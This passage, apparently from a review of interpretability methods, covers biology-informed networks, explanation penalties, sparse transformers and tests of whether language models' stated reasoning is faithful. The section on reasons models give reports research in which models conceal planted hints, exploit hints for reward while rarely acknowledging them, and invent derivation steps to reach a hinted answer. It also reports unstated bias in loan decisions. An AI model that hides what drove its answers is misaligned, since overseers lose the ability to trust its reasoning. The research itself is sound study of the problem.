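An average over ordinary text can also hide rare behaviour. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a central purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron with one clear function on common prompts may have another on untested prompts, and switching off its weak activations could remove that second function while barely changing average loss.

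Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greater, but not in the neurons, where overlapping features would create too much noise. If this is right, investigators could use neurons to study what an MLP computes but would still need a sparsity prior, or well-chosen pairs, to interpret the residual stream.

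Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break down whole models into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now gives more attention to catching misaligned behaviour and tracing the causes of particular incidents. For that work, a unit only has to let researchers predict how an intervention will affect the behaviour they are studying.

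## Building known mechanisms into a model

Sparse autoencoders and probes add assumptions after a network is trained. Engineers can also build assumptions into the design or the training, so that the explanation follows from how they built the network. This risks circularity, because if the design forces a network to work through known biological pathways, any explanation will be in terms of those pathways, whether or not they matter. One way to check is to build in false assumptions and see whether the results change.

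### Networks wired like a cell

In a biology-informed network, each internal unit stands for a gene or a *pathway*, a group of genes that work together on a task in the cell. Databases of known biology determine which units connect. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known example, P-NET, on 1,013 prostate cancers to distinguish primary tumours from treatment-resistant metastatic ones. Each gene has three inputs, which record mutations, extra copies and lost copies. These inputs connect only to that gene's unit, which connects only to the pathways the gene belongs to, and those pathways connect to broader biological processes.

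P-NET scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With up to 500 training samples, it did significantly better than a fully connected network with the same number of parameters. The researchers then scored each unit's importance with DeepLIFT, a method that divides credit for the output among the units. Well-known prostate cancer genes such as AR, PTEN and TP53 ranked highly, as did some less expected ones, including MDM4.

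Elmarakeby and colleagues followed up MDM4 in the laboratory. The MDM4 protein can block TP53, which suppresses tumours. In a large screen, cancer cells with extra MDM4 activity resisted a standard drug, enzalutamide. Disabling MDM4 slowed growth in several cell lines, and a drug that inhibits MDM4 worked better on cells with an intact TP53 gene.

These experiments are good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer, but not that the network's design was needed to find it. Extra copies of MDM4 were much more common in the resistant tumours, so a simple count could have pointed to the same gene. The gene-disabling experiment used a fluorescent protein as its control, rather than a human gene that P-NET had ranked low, so it can't show whether highly ranked genes pass such tests more often than others.

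### Rankings that come from the wiring

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. The networks predicted about equally well, but the importance of some units changed. In two of the upper layers, the most important unit in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. The problem was worse in DTox, a similar network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. Correlations between the importance scores from pairs of training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs gave almost opposite rankings.

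Averaging over many runs helps with this, but it can't remove a bias that every run shares. Suppose each gene adds 0.01 to the output. A pathway with 50 genes then adds 0.50 and a pathway with two genes adds 0.02, even if neither has any special connection to cancer. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used two controls to measure this kind of bias:

- They gave every gene a mutation and extra copies in all the metastatic samples, and neither in the primary ones. Every gene then predicts the label perfectly, so any differences in importance must come from the wiring.
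- They assigned the labels at random, so the network could learn nothing that would hold for new patients.

In both cases, some units consistently received high scores. With random labels, the scores were about as large as the real ones and correlated with them at 0.48. P-NET already adjusts for the number of direct connections a unit has, but a unit's importance also depended on how many other units could reach it through longer paths.

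The researchers then subtracted each unit's average score under random labels from its average real score. AR and MDM4 still had positive scores, but TP53's became negative. They also trained P-NET separately on four types of cancer. The correlations between importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. The corrected scores are evidently more specific to each cancer, but this doesn't prove they are more accurate, because different cancers share some biology.

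The negative score shows that TP53 would have ranked at least as highly if the labels had been meaningless, so its original rank was poor evidence. P-NET may still use TP53, and changing a patient's TP53 entries would test directly whether the gene drives the model's output.

### Replacing the biology with random links

*Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the biological prior improves performance. In 15 models that use pathway databases, the study replaced the known links with the same number of random ones. No model did significantly better with the real biology. Three did significantly better with random links, though by small margins, such as 0.897 against 0.892. P-NET scored 0.899 with its real links and between 0.887 and 0.896 with random ones, a difference well within the variation between runs.

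If a biology-informed network outperforms a fully connected one, that doesn't show that the biology helped, because the networks also differ in their number of connections. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a review from July 2025, reports that PINNet, which detects Alzheimer's disease from gene activity, outperformed models without biological knowledge. But Caranzano and colleagues found that PINNet scored 0.974 with either real or random links.

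Random links also had little effect on which genes looked important. In DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will return, the 100 top-ranked features included 21 known tumour-related ones with the real links and 20 with random links. This is mildly reassuring about the gene rankings, since the signal seems to come from the patients' data, but more worrying for claims about pathways. In a randomly wired network, a unit labelled "cell cycle" is connected to an arbitrary set of genes, and one can't tell from the network's accuracy that the label is wrong.

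A gentler test keeps the known links and adds false ones. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added 100 random links to LEMBAS, a network that simulates how signals travel through a cell. They trained 50 models for each combination of three data sets and three strengths of a penalty on large weights. In seven of the nine combinations, the false links ended up with smaller weights than the original ones.

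Both exceptions came from the larger of the two real data sets, at the two weaker penalties, and one of these settings gave the best predictions on that data. So tuning a model for accuracy alone may keep the false links. The measure also compares groups of links, so a small weight alone doesn't show that a particular link is false. Random links are probably easier to reject than the mistakes in real databases, which tend to be biologically plausible. Training also can't add a true link that the database lacks.

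P-NET's developers have since tested whether it can find a signal they planted. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) split real tumour samples at random into two groups and changed how often one gene was mutated in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted the group better than chance, it ranked that gene first. This is better evidence than the rediscovery of well-known genes, because nothing in the network's wiring favoured the planted gene. However, P-NET missed even strong effects when the mutation was very rare, occurring in only one in 1,000 samples in the unaltered group.

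Miller and colleagues also added inherited variants to the tumour data. BRCA2, a gene known to contribute to metastasis, rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes in the model's ranking, although the predictions did not improve. When P-NET used only certain inherited variants, BRCA2 ranked first, but the predictions were poor, and the team's simulations show that rankings from such a model are unreliable. The rise to 78th is more persuasive. Repeating the comparison with random labels would show how much of that rise came simply from giving the BRCA2 unit more data.

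### Penalties on explanations

When engineers know what a model should *not* use, they can penalise it during training for relying on that feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced one such penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, their loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σ_d [ Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ ]²

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. In the second part, a person sets Aₙ_d to 1 if feature d should not matter in case n, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in that feature, and λ sets the strength of this second penalty.

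For the X-ray classifier, someone would mark the pixels that contain the hospital's code. Training would then favour a classifier whose output has a small derivative with respect to those pixels, meaning it barely changes when they change slightly. But this doesn't guarantee that erasing the code has no effect. If the score jumps by 0.30 once the code is half visible and is flat on either side of that point, the derivative is 0 both with the full code and without it, but erasing the code still changes the score by 0.30. The classifier may also switch to another sign of the hospital, such as the date format. Erasing each of these signs after training would reveal both problems.

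Rieger, Singh and others penalised the contributions of whole groups of features in *Interpretations Are Useful* (2020):

L = prediction loss + λ Σₙ Σ_S | β(xₙ, S) − eₙ_S |

Here β is the contribution of feature group S to the output, calculated by following the group's share of the signal through the network. The target eₙ_S is the contribution a person wants the group to have, often 0.

They tested this on handwritten digits with a different colour for each digit. They reversed the colours in the test images, so a network that relied on colour would get almost everything wrong. An ordinary network was right 0.2% of the time, and the penalty from Ross and colleagues made no difference. The newer penalty raised accuracy to 31.0%, which is better than guessing but still poor for such an easy task.

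The earlier penalty probably failed because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so nobody could mark some pixels as irrelevant. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of each pixel on its own, since a single pixel reveals the colour but not the shape. They had to know in advance that colour was the shortcut and how it differed from shape. Explanation penalties can therefore remove a shortcut only after someone has found it. To partly get around this, Ross and colleagues proposed training a series of models, penalising each for using the features that earlier models relied on, and letting an expert choose among them.

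### Training a network to respond to swaps

*Interchange intervention training* takes the agreement that interchange interventions measure, between a network and a proposed algorithm, and makes it a training goal:

minimise over θ: Σ D( A(b ← s), N_θ(b ← s) )

A and N_θ are again the answers of the algorithm and the network after matching swaps, and D measures the difference between them. Distributed alignment search has a similar objective, but it adjusts the alignment map and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas here the engineer chooses the map and adjusts the weights θ.

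In the network that adds three numbers, for example, an engineer could choose which neurons should hold a + b and adjust the weights until swapping those neurons' values between inputs gives the algorithm's answers. After enough training, the neurons should behave like a + b on new inputs too. A high score on new swaps then shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence of how networks normally add.

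Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, used this training to explain classifiers that combine images and text. They keep the classifier fixed and train a separate explainer, so the "algorithm" to imitate is the classifier's own final stage. The explainer works as follows:

1. GPT-2 receives the classifier's internal representation of an input and writes an explanation.
2. A small network turns GPT-2's word scores back into a representation.
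3. A copy of the classifier's final stage predicts a class from it.

The training loss has four parts:

L = L_text + L_match + L_swap + L_weights

The first part rewards text that resembles the reference explanations, most of them written by people. The second makes the copy's predictions match the classifier's. The third swaps the activations of a random 20% of neurons between two inputs, in both the original final stage and the copy, and penalises any difference in the outputs. The fourth keeps the two sets of weights similar.

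To test the explainer, they altered the classifier's internal representations to change its answer, then checked whether the explainer's answer changed too. Their composite score combines agreement with the share of cases where the explainer gave a usable answer. The full method scored best in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and data set. In one test on hateful memes, it scored 52.65, compared with 10.53 without the swap and weight losses.

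That increase is less impressive when broken down. The swap and weight losses raised the share of usable answers from 5.71% to 50.10%, but agreement among those answers fell from 67.86 to 55.40.

More importantly, the test checks the predicted class, not the stated reason. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier if training fully achieves its goals. But the swaps compare the two final stages, and the copy reads GPT-2's word scores, so the written reason doesn't have to match what drove the decision. In one example, the classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on, and the explanation was that the picture was black and white. The researchers suggest that this reveals a shortcut. Adding colour to the picture and running the classifier again would test this.

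### Models that can answer "what if" questions

In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) design models around the counterfactual questions a user wants to ask. They start with *concept-based models*, which estimate named features of an image and then predict the label from those features alone. The features may affect each other, so counterfactuals may be harder to answer with these models than they seem.

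Suppose a model rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and a photo shows both. Smiling makes cheekbones more likely to look high. To predict the rating if the person had not been smiling, we need to know whether the cheekbones would still have looked high. Hwang and colleagues give two causal models that fit the same data perfectly, but the probability that the cheekbones would still have looked high is 30% in one and 50% in the other. As with the noise models for refusals, no amount of ordinary data can show which model is right.

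They call a type of model *causally interpretable* for a question if all models of that type that fit the same data give the same answer. If T is the set of features that the model uses and W is the set the question would change, this is true exactly when

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

where ND(W) contains the features that W does not affect, directly or indirectly. The model may use the features in the question and anything they don't influence, but none of their consequences. The answer is then

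P(Ŷ_w′ | x) = Σ_t P(Ŷ | w′, t∖W) P(t | x)

In words, estimate the features from the image, change the one in question, keep the others, and run the classifier again.

The rule requires only a list of each feature's consequences, not the full causal graph. In the X-ray example, a classifier could use any of three features: the hospital, its marker and the lung patch.

| Question | Features the classifier may use |
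|---|---|
| What if the marker had been absent? | All three |
| What if the patient had gone to the other hospital, if patients catch pneumonia on the wards? | Hospital only |
| The same question, if doctors refer people there because they have pneumonia | Hospital and lung patch |

The second row shows how much accuracy a classifier can lose. If the choice of hospital affects who gets pneumonia, it also affects the lung patch, so the classifier is not allowed to use the patch. In the simplified example, the patch identifies every case. Without it, the best available rule is to call everyone healthy, which is right for 75% of patients if each hospital supplies half the images.

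Hwang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general, since allowing more questions can shrink the set of usable features but never enlarge it. They also tested it on artificial images in which the digit affects whether a bar appears at the top. The most accurate model used the digit, its colour and the bar, but estimates of how it would respond to a different digit were wrong. The estimates were correct for a less accurate model that used only the digit and its colour.

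They also conclude that models that work directly from pixels can never answer such questions. That is true of questions about changes in the world when the investigator has only observational data, but not of direct tests such as erasing the marker. An investigator who knows the equations that link the features, as in LIBERTy, can also calculate the total effect. Giving up accuracy makes the most sense when users will often ask about total effects and nobody knows those equations.

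### Weight-sparse transformers

All of these priors specify part of the explanation, such as which genes belong together, which pixels are irrelevant, or which features affect others. Gao and others at OpenAI used a less specific prior in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. This constraint limits how many connections each neuron has, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once.

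For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the behaviour, replacing the removed parts with their average activations. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar prediction errors. One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the answer to the end of the text.

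Nobody built this method into the model, so finding the circuit is more of a discovery than finding a pathway in P-NET, where the pathways were built in. The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model decides how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A longer list should dilute that signal, so they expected the model to close too few brackets, and it did.

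Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show how an ordinary model performs the same task, because the sparsity constraint may have led training to a different method. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models alongside existing ones, with connections that translate activations between the two, but the results are preliminary.

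## Testing the reasons a model gives for its answers

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, or read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Both kinds of explanation can be wrong about what drove the answer. Only the chain of thought can be a mediator between the question and the answer, because the model writes the other explanation after it has answered.

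Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of its computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on this assumption.

### The basic test

Stated reasons can go through the same kind of test as any other explanation:

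1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Insert or change one factor, taking the same care as with any edited input, and ask again.
3. See whether the answer changes.
4. See whether the stated reasons cite the factor.

| | The reasons cite the factor | The reasons don't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer changes** | Consistent with a faithful explanation | Unfaithful: the explanation omits a driver |
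| **The answer stays the same** | Unfaithful: the explanation credits something that made no difference | Consistent with a faithful explanation |

A model cites a factor only when it gives it as a reason for its answer, so repeating an applicant's gender while summarising a CV doesn't count. The bottom-left verdict is less certain than the top-right one, because a factor can matter even if changing it alone has no effect, as in the example of the two rocks and the bottle. Answers can also change by chance, so investigators need to repeat the test or use many questions.

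### Planted hints

In most experiments of this kind, researchers plant a hint and examine only the top row of the table. In 2023, Turpin and others gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for whatever answer they had chosen.

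In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and others tested models trained to reason at length. They added six types of hint to exam questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

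Young then tried similar hints on 12 *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% when the hint supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was supposedly the model's own earlier answer.

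DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judging was more lenient. Judging Qwen3.5-27B by a second method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three models, raised its score from 68.3% to 98.9%. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing conditions within a study than as fixed properties of a model.

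In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not be told about the hint. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that used 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Experiments that plant only wrong answers may therefore overstate how often a model discloses its sources.

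Models that act as agents also pick up influences from emails, notes and other material they retrieve. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, built 5,000 cases that reveal a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. The preference appears either in a short summary or in raw material such as browser history, and the same text arrives either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. Their main measure is

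unrecorded adoption = F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

All 15 open-weight models tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Unrecorded adoption of the preference was 0.03 to 0.21 higher when it came from a tool than from the user. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them and widened it in four.

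Part of the gap may come from coincidence. On a question with two sides, an answer can match the user's preference without being influenced by it, and then the model has no decision to follow the preference to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the same model took no firm position without the preference. But answers followed the preference less often when a tool supplied raw material (43%) than when the user supplied a summary (58%). If tool results influence models less, more of the matches in the tool cases will be coincidences.

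### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

Hints are artificial, so *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches for drivers that nobody planted. A language model reads a few inputs and proposes factors that might affect the tested model's decisions. For each factor, the method produces two versions of many inputs, one with the factor and one without. It flags the factor if the decisions shift significantly in one direction and the tested model's reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decisions differ.

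Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a loan officer, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the application pairs where its decisions differed. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one application and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

The 12.4% is hard to interpret because some of the decisions may have differed by chance. The reported effect and significance level, over 2,500 applications, imply that decisions differed in about 350 pairs, with roughly 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 going the other way. If those 130 are noise, and a similar number of the 220 are too, religion explains only about 90 pairs, and the model was right not to cite it in the rest. But the model cited religion in only about 43 pairs altogether. Even if all 43 were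 among the 90, its reasoning omitted religion in about half the cases where religion made the difference.

### Causal concept faithfulness

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, cover both rows of the table by measuring every concept in a question. They use GPT-4o to list the concepts and to write versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. They then collect 50 responses to each version and estimate two quantities for each concept C in question x:

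effect(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

citation rate(x, C) = share of explanations that imply C influenced the answer

Here Y is the model's answer and c′ is an alternative value of the concept. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The *causal concept faithfulness* of the explanations is the correlation, across the question's concepts, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

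In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, or answer "undetermined". GPT-4o gave these results:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The activity they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
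| Each man's wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model pools information across questions to reduce noise.

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help, even though the question was just as ambiguous. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the model avoid judgements when a question mentions social groups. If so, the explanation was unfaithful because it omitted this safeguard, but that is less worrying than omitting a prejudice.

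The table is more informative than the score, because the score is a correlation and ignores scale. If three concepts had effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, explanations that cited them only 1%, 2% and 3% of the time would still score a perfect 1. The comparison between models is also uncertain. Over 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.56, but their plausible ranges overlap (0.42 to 1.00 and 0.24 to 0.86).

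### Whether an explanation draws on the cause

Suppose a model follows an expert's hint and then explains that it trusted the expert. The explanation is correct, but the model may have produced it by guessing the connection between the hint and the answer, as an outside reader would. An explanation that leaves out the hint is ambiguous too, because the hint may still have influenced how the model wrote the explanation. Editing the input can show whether an explanation matches the cause of the answer, but not whether it draws on the computation that produced the answer.

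Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for such a link inside small language models. Each multiple-choice question began with a statement that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, the statement raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. When asked to explain the answer, the models attributed it to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

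The hint is still in the prompt while the model explains itself, so finding information about it in the activations proves little. Eftekharizadeh therefore compared each internal intervention with a *matched null*, a similar intervention without the information about which option the expert chose. Only the difference counts as evidence:

specificity = Δ(intervention) − Δ(null)

Δ is the change in the explanation run. For the third intervention in the table, Δ = 1 means the model's next-word probabilities moved as far as they would have if the expert had named a different wrong option.

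| Intervention | Matched null | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch or disable parts of the explanation run to find a few that carry the hint's effect | Random parts of the same kind from the same layers | The best parts recovered 1.85 times as much as random ones, below the required 2 |
| Patch activations from the answer run into the explanation run | Activations from a run with a different hint | Almost the same effect with either hint (0.194 and 0.189) |
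| Erase or swap a direction that encodes the expert's choice | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, and a random direction with similar geometry | The largest effect was 0.0028, and the scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of it |

That largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, shows why the choice of null matters. The direction predicted the expert's choice very accurately, and erasing it had a clearly larger effect than erasing the random direction. A researcher who used only the random control would have reported a success. But the rule fixed in advance required the null to reproduce clearly less than half the effect, and the scrambled direction reproduced more than that.

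A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test when Eftekharizadeh swapped the direction's value, with an effect of 0.00047. But the swap changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled null did and about twelve times as much as the random one, which could explain the difference. The experiment also kept the answer fixed while the hint changed, so the new hint did not match the answer. The model may have responded to that mismatch rather than to the option the expert chose.

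Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not establish a link. That caution is justified because the third intervention edits one direction at one position and leaves the expert's words in the prompt, where the model can process them again as it generates its explanation.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

If a model's stated reasons reflect how it decides, they should help people predict its answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The test doesn't rely on planted hints because stronger models increasingly ignore them.

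In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for another real patient who differs in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the gain is

(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

An improvement from 80% to 86% is 6 of the 20 percentage points available, or 30% of the possible gain. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible gain. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations also help human participants, though the benefit depends on how researchers construct the new cases.

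Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations kept about 90% of the gain, so most of the gain doesn't depend on such knowledge. This is consistent with models often reconstructing their reasons as an outsider would.

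Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictor models into predicting the next answer incorrectly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve.

These results are compatible with those from planted hints because the two kinds of test measure different things. A loan explanation that cites debt and income will help predict most decisions, even if it omits religion, which decided a few of them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, similarly compares written reasoning to a scratchpad, which can be informative without recording everything that affected the answer.

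Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint may make reasoning incomplete without making it unfaithful. They separate the hint's effect on the probability p of the hinted answer into two parts:

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here x and x_h are the question without and with the hint, and c and c_h are the reasoning the model writes in each case. For hints attributed to a professor, three small models showed a clear indirect effect on all three data sets, even when the reasoning seemed not to mention the hint. The hint therefore affected the answer partly through the reasoning. However, the model used to judge whether a text mentioned the hint detected only 31% of the real mentions. Two of the study's other tests gave similar results on texts that contained none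 of the hint's words.

A hint can affect a model's answer through its written reasoning even when that reasoning misrepresents the hint's role. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and ended at 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the hint. Someone who checked the derivation might find the invented step but would not learn that the 4 came from the hint.

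## Checking that a finding is not an artefact

Eftekharizadeh's scrambled-label control reproduced most of an effect that could otherwise have passed for a discovery. An *artefact* is a result that comes from the method or the data, not from the mechanism it seems to reveal. Investigators can look for artefacts with five checks, which are best run in this order:

| Check | Error it catches | How the error shows |
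|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on untrained networks | The result doesn't depend on anything the network learned | Untrained networks give similar results |
| Allow for the number of tests | Some results are due to chance | They disappear at a stricter threshold |
| Look for rival explanations | The evidence fits several incompatible explanations | Another circuit or algorithm scores just as well |
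| Try the method on a network with a known mechanism | The method misses real parts or reports false ones | Its answer differs from the known one |
| State the assumptions and test at least one | The claim is stronger than the evidence | The conclusion changes if the assumption fails |

### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions. The analysis had tested many places at once without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce by chance.

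*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks is open to similar mistakes. Its main example is a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over the words in each sentence. At each layer, they looked for directions that correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and some correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A simple probe trained on the same activations also did better than guessing.

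The correlations were weak, and the researchers expect them to disappear once they correct for the number of tests. The probe's accuracy is probably genuine, but it doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment. A random network's activations still depend on whether a sentence contains "wonderful" or "dreadful", and a probe can learn the difference.

Guessing is therefore too easy a standard. The proposed test runs the same method on B copies of the network with new random weights and calculates

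p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network, and 7 of 100 untrained networks match or beat it. Then p = 8/101 ≈ 0.08, which is above the 5% threshold. With 20 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so 20 can be enough for a single test.

The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on random networks. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only at the middle layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. A task that depends on word order, such as telling "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the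 dog", would probably separate trained from random networks more clearly.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations in Pythia-160m. Here the researchers kept the model's trained word table and randomised only the layers above it. A probe on the word table alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe on the output of the random layers accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones by the end of the network, but much of the location information was already in the word table.

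The choice of control depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while randomising every weight except the word embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted any labels. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, which takes little compute and suits claims about single neurons. It doesn't help with an ordinary linear probe, which performs equally well after a rotation.

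The paper recounts an earlier control of this kind from 2018, when Adebayo and others tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks right to a person even if the network can't recognise birds. More recently, researchers used the same control to show that flexible alignment maps scored 100% on untrained language models, and that sparse autoencoder features were often as easy to describe in random transformers as in trained ones.

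*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four kinds:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on chance, such as the random seed or the choice of data.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when an investigator looks for a straight direction and the network stores the variable along a curve.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
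- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: the investigator measures one thing and reports another, such as measuring whether a probe can read sentiment and reporting that the network computes it.

The random BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch. Untrained controls catch many mismatches, and standard statistical methods address estimation error. Misspecification leaves a large error after the search for an explanation, so investigators should report that error. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem because more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

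### Many tests at once

Suppose an investigator takes 50 directions at each of 13 layers and tests all 650 for a correlation with sentiment. Even if none is related to sentiment, an average of 32.5 (650 × 0.05) will be significant at the 5% level. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to be significant, although it accounts for only about 1% of the variation. A chart with 32 highlighted cells can easily look like a discovery, especially if several fall in the same layer.

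The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it becomes 0.05/650 ≈ 0.00008, which requires a correlation of about 0.23. This keeps the probability of any false hit at or below 5%, but it can miss weak real effects.

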